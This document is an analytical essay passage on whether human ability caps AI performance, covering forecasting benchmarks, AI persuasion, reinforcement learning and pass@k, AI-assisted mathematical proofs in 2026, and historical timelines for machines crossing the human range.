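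Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes three limits on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. In medical research, a more intelligent machine would still need trials in patients. Kapoor and Narayanan think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people.

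Missing knowledge can also look like chance. Suppose half of the candidates who seem to have a 70% chance really have a 95% chance, and the other half have 45%. A forecaster who can tell them apart, perhaps by reading the polls better, has an expected score of about 0.15 instead of 0.21. The ceiling therefore depends on what information a forecaster can get and use. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives a real example from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On 3,175 questions, market prices had an average Brier score of 0.084, while prices on the same questions ten days later scored 0.077.

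Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that weather forecasting has improved steadily, but they don't expect similar progress in predicting people's lives, hit films or pandemics. *AI is not normal technology* replies that we can't tell how random the world is from our present understanding of it. This is a fair objection to inferring a ceiling from human performance alone, because if the best forecasters stop improving, they may have reached the limit set by chance, or they may all be missing the same pattern.

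### Tasks where people decide what is right

People's opinions can also set a ceiling on performance, because they determine the right answer in some tasks, such as interpreting a sentence. If 70% of readers take a remark as a joke and the majority's reading counts as correct, a program can beat a reader chosen at random but can at best match the majority.

Cunningham sees two possible reasons why a program might outscore people on tests of this kind. The program may be more consistent than people, or it may have beaten amateurs on a test whose answers came from experts. He allows for rare exceptions, such as sentences made up almost entirely of the word "buffalo", which are grammatical but baffle most readers.

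When people's opinions set the standard, AI has less room to outperform humans at judging things than at making them. An audience decides whether a joke is funny, so a critic can't prove the audience wrong, but a program could still write jokes that make more people laugh than any comedian's do. Cunningham describes a similar difference with pictures. He says programs roughly match the average person at recognising what an image shows but are far better than people at producing an image to fit a description.

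The evidence he cites on creative ideas is more modest. Koivisto and Grassini asked GPT-4 and people recruited online to think of original uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The people earned £2 for about 13 minutes' work. Human raters scored GPT-4's ideas about one standard deviation above the average person's, but the gap was smaller when the researchers compared only each participant's best idea. The study compared GPT-4 with ordinary people doing a short task, so it doesn't show how much room there is above a professional writer.

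### Forecasts compared with superforecasters

ForecastBench is the most direct test of the forecasting prediction. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who answered a single set of questions in July 2024. Models answer newer questions, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty.

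Models have improved quickly. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put GPT-4.5's Brier score at 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Models had already overtaken the public's median forecast. Later that year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected that models would close it in November 2026.

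AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a small lead for either side.

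ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price, so part of their score may come from the market. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying that price. The figures below use an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
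| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. None did significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the price when tested on their own, and Dominus thinks it is fair to test them that way because other people had singled them out before his analysis. However, the institute had singled out Cassi because it ranked first, so any luck that helped it rank first also helps it in that test.

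Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some of the market questions need little judgement. One asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which sports data can help answer. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but both concerns are reasonable.

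A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report objected that the comparison was unfair to AI, because the median of a group is usually more accurate than one of its members. But Kapoor and Narayanan had teams of trained people in mind, so a group is the right comparison for testing their prediction. Cassi also combines several models, so it benefits from averaging too.

Other evidence is less favourable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026 on a scale used by the forecasting platform Metaculus, compared with 36 for top professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, warns that earlier claims of parity hadn't ruled out noise or leaked answers. Leakage can happen when researchers test a system on past events and its web searches return pages written after the outcome.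 One such system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, a gap much too small to show which forecasts better.

Parity with superforecasters doesn't show whether people were near the limit, because models would reach that level whether they were going to stop there or pass it. The institute had estimated that models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that continues for another year or two, people clearly weren't at the limit. If progress stalls near the human score, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument will look much stronger. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the comparison that uses forecasts from 2024.

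In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 60% probability that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Beating either superforecasters without AI assistance or well-regarded forecasting platforms would count. By August, ForecastBench had not clearly shown AI doing either. Its market questions are also unlikely to show a large lead, because half of them are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If those prices are about right, even a perfect forecaster could do only slightly better than the market on those questions.

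### Persuasion against people's interests

Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests. They criticise an evaluation in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In other tests, participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so an AI's success at this is weak evidence that it could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

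AI has become more persuasive in ordinary arguments. Cunningham's 2023 survey cited six papers that compared text by language models with text by people, and none showed a clear advantage for the models. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 controlled study in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the listener, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. The study counts against the idea that ordinary people are already as persuasive as anyone can be. It leaves the narrower prediction open, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate.

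The reply also mentions suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These cases raise the possibility that a chatbot can contribute to serious harm, but without a comparison they can't show that it is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator. Such a comparison would need people to give up something they wanted to keep. Researchers can't ethically make the stakes very high, so the prediction may remain hard to test at the stakes that matter most.

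The ceiling on persuasion is also less clear than the ceiling on election forecasting, where chance limits everyone's accuracy. The main limit on persuasion may be how firmly the listener resists, and a persuader who knows the listener better might overcome that. Kapoor and Narayanan say they aren't sure how much to allow for people's limited patience, which could matter a great deal if persuasion takes months of conversation.

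### Small advantages, speed and cost

Even if chance allows only a small advantage on each decision, the advantage can add up. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if an event happens, and the true probability is 70%. A buyer who knows this has a 30% chance of losing money on one contract. Buying one contract on each of 10,000 independent events costs $6,000 and pays back $7,000 on average, and the profit will almost certainly be between $850 and $1,150. The same ten-point difference improved the Brier score by only 0.01.

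The advantage adds up only if the events are largely independent. If all 10,000 contracts depended on the same election, the buyer would be making one large bet. The buyer also needs others to keep selling at 60 cents, but heavy buying would push the price up. Dominus's results suggest that few AI systems, if any, have an advantage over market prices.

AI that only matches human accuracy can still be valuable if it is faster or cheaper. The superforecasters in ForecastBench answered one set of questions in 2024, while AI systems have answered new sets every two weeks. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. If a forecast costs $10 now, it would cost 40 cents in two years at the slower rate. A company could then get forecasts for thousands of suppliers and shipments that would never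 justify hiring a panel of experts.

The same is true of persuasion. A swindler who succeeds with one person in 1,000 and talks to 20 people a day finds a victim about every 50 days. A program with the same success rate that talks to 100,000 people a day finds about 100 victims daily.

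## Whether training produces abilities and ideas absent from the human data

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so its skill at Go can't have come from human games. A language model starts by training on an enormous amount of human writing, so the origin of its skills is much harder to trace. Reinforcement learning may teach it something new, or may only make it use what it learned in pretraining more often.

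### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers try to separate these two possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes ten attempts at each of 50 problems and solves 30 of them at least once, its pass@10 is 60%. When a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

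1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 10%, the chance is 65% after ten attempts and almost 100% after a hundred. Pass@1 therefore measures what a user can expect from a single answer, while pass@k for a large *k* comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. Reinforcement learning then raises that chance to 90% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four.

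| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the ninth.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from several families with versions trained with verifiable rewards, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when *k* was large.

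Training that rewards correct answers can make a model lose some correct solutions, because it reinforces only the answers the model produces during training. If a model tries each problem eight times per round, a solution that works once in 1,000 attempts will be missing from 99.2% of rounds. In those rounds, updates for other problems change the same weights, which can make the solution even rarer.

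Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base models assigned to the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the base models could already produce this reasoning, and that the trained models' abilities came from the base models and stayed within their limits. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, added new patterns of reasoning. The network could evidently learn such patterns, so the limit on the other trained models came from their training method.

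### When a rare success counts as an ability

Solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts may be luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which AI researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random gives a 63% chance of finding the right answer within 1,000 attempts. When a model gets many attempts per problem, a high score on such a test means little unless the reasoning behind the answers is also sound.

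Even when the reasoning is sound, a rare success is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A company with a proof checker can run 1,000 attempts overnight and keep the one that passes, so for the company the model already has the ability, though using it costs about 1,000 times as much as a single attempt. A patient who asks for a diagnosis cannot pick the right answer out of 1,000, so for the patient, training that raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 0.1% to 90% creates an ability, wherever the knowledge came from.

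Showing that a base model could have produced some piece of reasoning also proves little, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 90%. The chance of writing the whole proof is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 10^46, so no feasible amount of sampling would produce it. If training raises the probability of each token to 99.9%, the chance becomes 37%. This calculation ignores other valid proofs, but it means that "already in the base model" can describe either something the model does once in a thousand attempts or something it would almost never do.

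### Longer and harder training

In *ProRL*, also from 2025, researchers at NVIDIA reached a more optimistic conclusion than Yue and colleagues. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon, so they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model beat the original at both small and large *k* on many tasks, and solved some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt. Single-attempt scores rose by about 55 percentage points on logic puzzles and about 15 on mathematics.

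The range of solvable problems grew most where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, the range stayed the same or shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Before the experiment, the original model had also been trained on the output of a much larger reasoning model, which included a lot of good mathematical reasoning. The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Practice adds little in areas that pretraining and distillation have already covered well, but it can add a great deal in others.

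The order of the problems may matter as much as the amount of practice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Suppose, for example, that a task has three stages and an untrained model gets through each one 1% of the time. It completes the task once in a million attempts, so reinforcement learning on the full task would almost never have a success to reward. If the model first practises problems with only the first stage, it succeeds once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Once it gets through that stage 90% of the time, it completes problems with two stages 0.9% of the time, so it can learn the second stage in the same way, and then the third. When it gets through each stage 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 73% of the time.

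A controlled experiment from Carnegie Mellon University, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), points to the same conditions. The researchers used artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were hard but not out of reach. The models could also apply their reasoning in an unfamiliar kind of setting, but only if pretraining had included at least a little material of that kind.

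That restriction is less severe than it sounds, because today's pretraining data touch on almost every subject people have written about. It would matter most for concepts nobody has written about yet.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues credit the idea of an abstraction barrier to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation by itself can't discover new basic concepts, because something that experiences the world must first connect symbols to physical reality. People did this for concepts such as force and causality over thousands of years of watching, guessing and testing, and a language model receives the finished concepts. On this view, AI systems improved quickly on benchmarks because they were mastering knowledge that people had already defined and could check, and their superhuman results might come only from speed and memory.

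Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Isaac Newton. The text would contain no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

This seems right, but it sets a standard that no person has met. Newton published his theory of gravitation in 1687, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. Many people each contributed a small part of the progress made in those 228 years. A model that failed to reach relativity from the text of the 1680s would have done no worse than anyone alive at the time. To compare the model with a single brilliant person, we would have to test it on one step, such as getting from the physics of 1911 to that of 1915.

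Lerchner's hypothesis also combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that text alone isn't enough for new concepts, and the other is that only something with experiences can find them. If a model discovered a new concept in raw telescope data, that would cast doubt on the second claim but not the first. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question, and suggest that to get past it, systems may need to learn from sensors and through their own actions.

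### Models that know only the past

A few groups have trained models on old text. In late 2025, researchers at the universities of Zurich and Cologne described Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights, trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text with cut-off dates such as 1913 and 1929. The researchers wanted to study how people of the time thought, and did not ask the models to make discoveries.

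If such a model failed to propose relativity, we would learn little, because its training text is only about half of one per cent of the 15 trillion tokens that some modern models have had. People before 1913 may not have left enough writing to make up the difference. A success would also be hard to interpret, because digitised books often contain modern prefaces and footnotes, and a single misdated edition could reveal the theory to the model.

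Researchers at Harvard and MIT ran a cleaner version of one step, from the motion of the planets to the law behind it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* explains that they trained a network to predict orbits and then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics. The network predicted orbits well. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces between bodies, its answers implied the wrong law, and that law changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

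This failure to form a concept from data fits the abstraction barrier. However, the network's training target rewarded only predicting the next position, not finding a law. Johannes Kepler, too, described the orbits correctly decades before Newton explained them. The experiment supports the view that good prediction doesn't automatically lead to new concepts, but it didn't test a system rewarded for a short, general explanation.

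### Search with an automatic check

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, was an early case of a language model producing something useful that did not appear in any human text. The user supplies a program and a way to score it. The language model proposes changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the most promising versions go into the prompt for the next round. The process resembles natural selection, except that the mutations come from a model that has learned from a great deal of code, so fewer of them are useless.

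AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. Nobody had written the new method down, so the model can't have copied it, and exact algebra confirms that it works. But Strassen had already had the idea of trading multiplications for additions, and people had chosen the problem and how to score solutions. Genewein and colleagues also mention AlphaEvolve's improvements to the circuits of production chips.

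In The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, the AI researcher Zahavy argues that this kind of search can't produce a new framework of thought. AlphaEvolve needs a clear error signal that it can reduce step by step, which Einstein never had. Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive the consequences of general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions. The hard part was choosing those assumptions, and there was too little data to infer them from.

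Einstein did have some errors in Newton's theory to work with. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit shifts faster than the theory predicts, by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century. But a single number gives very little guidance. Some astronomers explained the discrepancy with an undiscovered planet, and a half-finished version of relativity would not necessarily have explained half of it. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, can immediately distinguish a 48-step method from a 49-step one. Zahavy's argument is therefore a good one for problems where partial progress earns no credit. It is less persuasive as a general claim about what language models can invent, because an incomplete proof earns no credit either, and AI systems have since found some remarkable proofs.

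### A new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had refuted a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture was that, among points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes this as the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area. People substantially improved on the result within weeks. The proof looks like a highly skilled combination of ideas that various experts already understood but nobody had put together.

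The Unique Games Conjecture is a better test of whether a model can construct something new. Suppose every member of a large club has to wear one of 100 colours, and certain pairs of members have a rule that fixes one member's colour once the other's is known. If every rule can be satisfied, it is easy to find out how: you pick a colour for one member, follow the rules from person to person, and try another colour if you run into a contradiction. But if the best arrangement satisfies only 99% of the rules, this method soon goes wrong, because you don't know which 1% to ignore.

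In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, even satisfying 1% of the rules is then NP-hard. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises the conjecture as a claim that some problems with many constraints are extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

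OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, and a version in the proof checker Lean confirms it. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, describes its contents. Proofs of this kind usually need a code, which records a choice with enough repetition that a few spot checks will expose most errors. The "long code", for example, records a choice among ten colours as the answers to all 1,024 yes-or-no questions of the form "is the colour in this set?" A noise test then checks whether the answers to two slightly different questions agree, as they usually should.

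Moshkovitz found that the proof used "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive method, instead of the long code or the related short code. Using a code with a noise test was a familiar approach, but this code was new to one of the people best placed to recognise it. She was responding within a day of the release, when, according to Aaronson, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs in the batch. She complained that this proof cited earlier work without explaining how it got round known obstacles. She also suspected that a more natural code might be enough, which would make the strange construction unnecessary, though still new.

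People were getting close without AI. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, after Minzer had spent seven years on related questions. Their proof also rests on a new code, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese account, *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). They heard rumours of OpenAI's result on 11 September and posted their 95-page paper three days later. So people could invent a code for this purpose, and the model found one that supports a stronger result.

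Another result in the same release is harder to explain as a repetition of human opinion, because most researchers expected the opposite. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether an ordinary yes-or-no lookup table could always give a quantum computer enough help to carry out any quantum operation efficiently. OpenAI's model proved that it could, although the proof doesn't provide an efficient way to build the table. The release also includes a way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^(9/4) steps, which Aaronson says takes a completely different approach from earlier methods.

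虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and, a day later, withdrew three because of sign errors and corrected 14 others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, marks which results have a Lean version and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without one could have problems. A new argument by a model is therefore most reliable where a proof checker has confirmed it, as one has for the Unique Games Conjecture.

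### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion, and a standard formula estimates that count with an error of only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error in counting the primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a group of independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof checkers had accepted it.

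Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. Mathematicians had already proved a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Stepanov, relies on functions that are zero many times over at the same point, and it is hard to find anything similar for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting. Claude then suggested how to imitate the repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. To study primes up to *x*, the chain needs about √*x* links, or about a million links for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

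The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to use mostly familiar ingredients. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is a one-sided bound on certain sums over primes. It relies on theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa-style bounds, all established tools of number theory. The remaining steps, which are well understood, show that a violation of the hypothesis would break that bound. Nobody seems to have thought of chaining so many theta lifts together before.

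Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in the argument. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. In October, five weeks before the hypothesis was proved, he still thought it was out of AI's reach and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

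Zador compared the proof with four others in Lean, three of them by humans, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He sorted the steps of each proof into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of its links joined steps from different fields, both the highest of the five. This fits the idea that a model trained on the literature of every field can make connections that specialists miss. But Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically from the names of files and results. The sample also included only two AI proofs, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

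Zador also likens the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, because every theorem follows from the axioms and finding a proof is a search through a vast tree of possible arguments. This is true, but it is equally true of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If such a search can't produce new ideas, then human mathematicians haven't produced any either.

A second problem, the invariant subspace problem, was solved in December. It concerns rules that move the points of a space but keep straight lines straight. Turning a globe is one such rule, and it leaves the line through the poles in place. The problem asks whether, in an infinite-dimensional space called Hilbert space, every rule of this kind that stretches distances by a limited amount must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. For example, one rule shifts an endless list of numbers one place to the right and puts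 a zero in front. The lists that begin with zero are a smaller part that this rule keeps within itself, because they still begin with zero after the shift.

An internal Claude research model found a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, and Anthropic published a paper and a Lean version of the proof on 2 December. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) independently rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three proof checkers, which all accepted it. Mathematicians had built similar counterexamples in the 1970s and 1980s, but only for other spaces, where distances don't behave as they do in ordinary geometry. The goal and general strategy were therefore about 40 years old, but the construction, which stacks many small shifting blocks, was new.

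Something similar happened with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September, OpenAI's model proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who also used language models, later announced a stronger solution. They started from work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced such blow-ups with rougher forces, and they credit them with the ideas that made their approach possible.

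### What would count as a new concept?

One defence of the abstraction barrier is that all these proofs reuse human concepts. People developed codes, theta lifts and Hilbert spaces, and also posed the questions. By this argument, AI has surpassed human mathematicians while still relying on their concepts and questions.

It isn't clear that the defence has a consistent standard for what would count against it. The audit in Go Check Yourself confirms that the invariant subspace proof depends on only three axioms that come with Lean. Lean's mathematical library builds calculus from the same three axioms, and nobody would say that calculus was therefore nothing new. Any new mathematical concept can be defined in terms of older ones, so having such a definition doesn't show whether a model's construction is new.

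A better test may be whether other people start to use the idea. Calculus counts as a great conceptual advance because it solved thousands of problems besides the ones Newton had in mind. The code from the Unique Games proof might help solve other problems too, or it might turn out to be a clumsy version of something simpler. Two months is too short to tell, and for now hardly anyone can follow the longer proofs. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proofs, as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs, which includes replacing a theorem's first proof with the right one. New concepts often become visible at that stage.

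Experts have already begun this work. In October, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that allows larger errors in the count of primes. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". If experts find reusable ideas in proofs like this, it will be harder to argue that models only rearrange what people have given them.

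The dispute over concepts matters less to the question of human-level performance than it may seem. Generations of mathematicians had all the known ingredients and did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Whether Claude invented a concept or combined old ones in a way no person had managed, its result went beyond what anyone had achieved. An abstraction barrier, if it exists, would limit the kind of advance AI can make, but AI can evidently still go well beyond the best people using concepts they already have.

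### Where checking takes an experiment

Mathematics may be a misleadingly easy case, because a computer can check a proof without any physical experiment. An AI system can propose a new physical law just as quickly, but Genewein and colleagues point out that someone then has to test the law against the world, and that computing power does little to speed this up. Chemical reactions take time, and heavy objects can move only so fast. New organisms and long-range weather are too complex to simulate precisely, so researchers can't always replace the experiment with a program.

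Testing a new theory can take years. Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, and it predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight. Astronomers could test this only when the moon blocked the sun's glare, and they first did so successfully during the eclipse of May 1919. A superhuman physicist with the same instruments would also have had to wait for an eclipse.

Besides testing existing ideas, experiments have often led people to new concepts by surprising them. This matters for Lerchner's hypothesis, which is about where ideas come from. The mathematics of 2026 doesn't test whether AI can find concepts this way, because none of the systems had to work out from raw measurements what to measure or what to call it. The orbit-predicting network faced something closer to such a test and failed. The barrier therefore remains a serious possibility in empirical science,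 though the evidence for it so far comes mainly from small models and thought experiments.

If this constraint is real, Genewein and colleagues think it would slow AI's improvement to the pace of empirical science. People work under the same constraint, so it wouldn't hold AI at their level. Suppose a research project takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments. An AI that thinks instantly would finish in eight years instead of ten, a modest improvement. If its hypotheses were also good enough to make half of the experiments unnecessary, it would finish in four.

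## Where AI performance now falls in the human range

The AI models of 2026 have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they also sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Few people have such uneven abilities, so it is hard to say where these systems fall in the human range. A system that reaches the level of ordinary people should soon pass everyone if the best people are only slightly better, but it could take years if they are much better.

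### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. All human brains share the same basic structure, so a scale long enough to include other animals would place all humans close together. If machines improve along that scale at a steady rate, they should take a long time to get from a chimpanzee's level to an ordinary person's, and very little time to get from there to Einstein's.

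Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts rejects this conclusion in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). Grace agrees that human brains are very similar, but says this implies little about how hard it is to design a better one. In Grace's analogy, a yard is full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can do several hundred miles an hour, while others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. You could fix a broken one in an afternoon, because someone has already done the hard work of designing it. But if you were building your own first car and it couldn't quite keep up with the broken ones, you might be two centuries away from building a fast one.

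Grace suggests that people may differ in the same way, because of faults in a shared design. Suppose each person carries about 400 slightly harmful mutations that affect the brain. New ones appear as fast as selection removes them, so the average stays the same, but by chance some people have 350 and others 450. The people with 350 may be much cleverer, although everyone's brain follows the same plan. We would see this spread whether better brains were easy or hard to design. Grace therefore doesn't treat it as evidence of that difficulty, unless the harm from a single mutation is closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly cleverer person.

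Grace's most extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. Machines surpassed dead people long ago, but that didn't mean they were about to surpass living ones. A commenter objected that electrical activity is the most important part of a brain, and a dead brain has none. Grace replied that this was her point, because brains that look alike can differ in very important ways.

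Another commenter thought a similar argument supports the claim that intelligence far above the human level is physically possible. Grace considers such intelligence likely but didn't see how the argument supports it. It might not, because if Einstein's brain simply had unusually few faults, as in the analogy, it may have been close to the best the human design can do, and going further would take a new design.

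Grace's argument removes one reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, but it isn't a reason to expect a slow crossing. Past cases give some indication of how long a crossing takes.

### How long machines have taken

The table gives rough dates for five tasks. The starting levels differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Task | Starting level | Level of the best people | Years |
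|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Nearly "better-than-average", 1959 | World title, 1994 | 35 |
| Chess | Expert in tournaments, 1978 | Beat the world champion, 1997 | 19 |
| Go | Casual player, early 1990s | Beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | About 25 |
| Recognising photographs (ImageNet) | Person with a little practice, 2013 | Person with more practice, 2015 | 2 |
| Competition mathematics | Doctoral student, 2022 | Olympiad gold medallist, 2025 | 3 |

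Machines spent decades within the human range in the board games. The chess figure covers only the upper part of that range, from a strong tournament player to the champion. These cases are evidence against the idea that a machine must pass through the human range quickly because human brains are alike.

Image recognition improved much faster. In the ImageNet contest, programs had to name the main object in a photograph. One person who had practised on 100 pictures got 12% of the test wrong, and another who had practised on 500 got about 5% wrong. The best program's error rate fell from just under 12% in 2013 to under 4% in 2015. Two people can't represent the human range, though, and a dog breeder would presumably have found the test easier, because it included more than 100 breeds of dog.

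These times include the years researchers spent looking for a method and the wait for faster computers. Once DeepMind had the method for AlphaGo Zero, the program went from random play to well above Lee Sedol's level in three days. This fits Grace's analogy, since the design took decades and running it took little time. A crossing can therefore be very fast if developers already have a working design and only need to train it for longer.

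The best-documented recent case is mathematics. Models scored below 7% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, on its release in 2021, and passed the doctoral student's 40% in 2022. According to Cunningham, the best score by April 2024 was 84%, still below the gold medallist's 90%, yet he lists 2023 as the year machines matched the best people. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed 16 months later.

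AI performance in programming contests followed a similar course. In 2024, Cunningham still placed computers below expert programmers. In September 2025, a Google DeepMind model reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study of how reliable models are.

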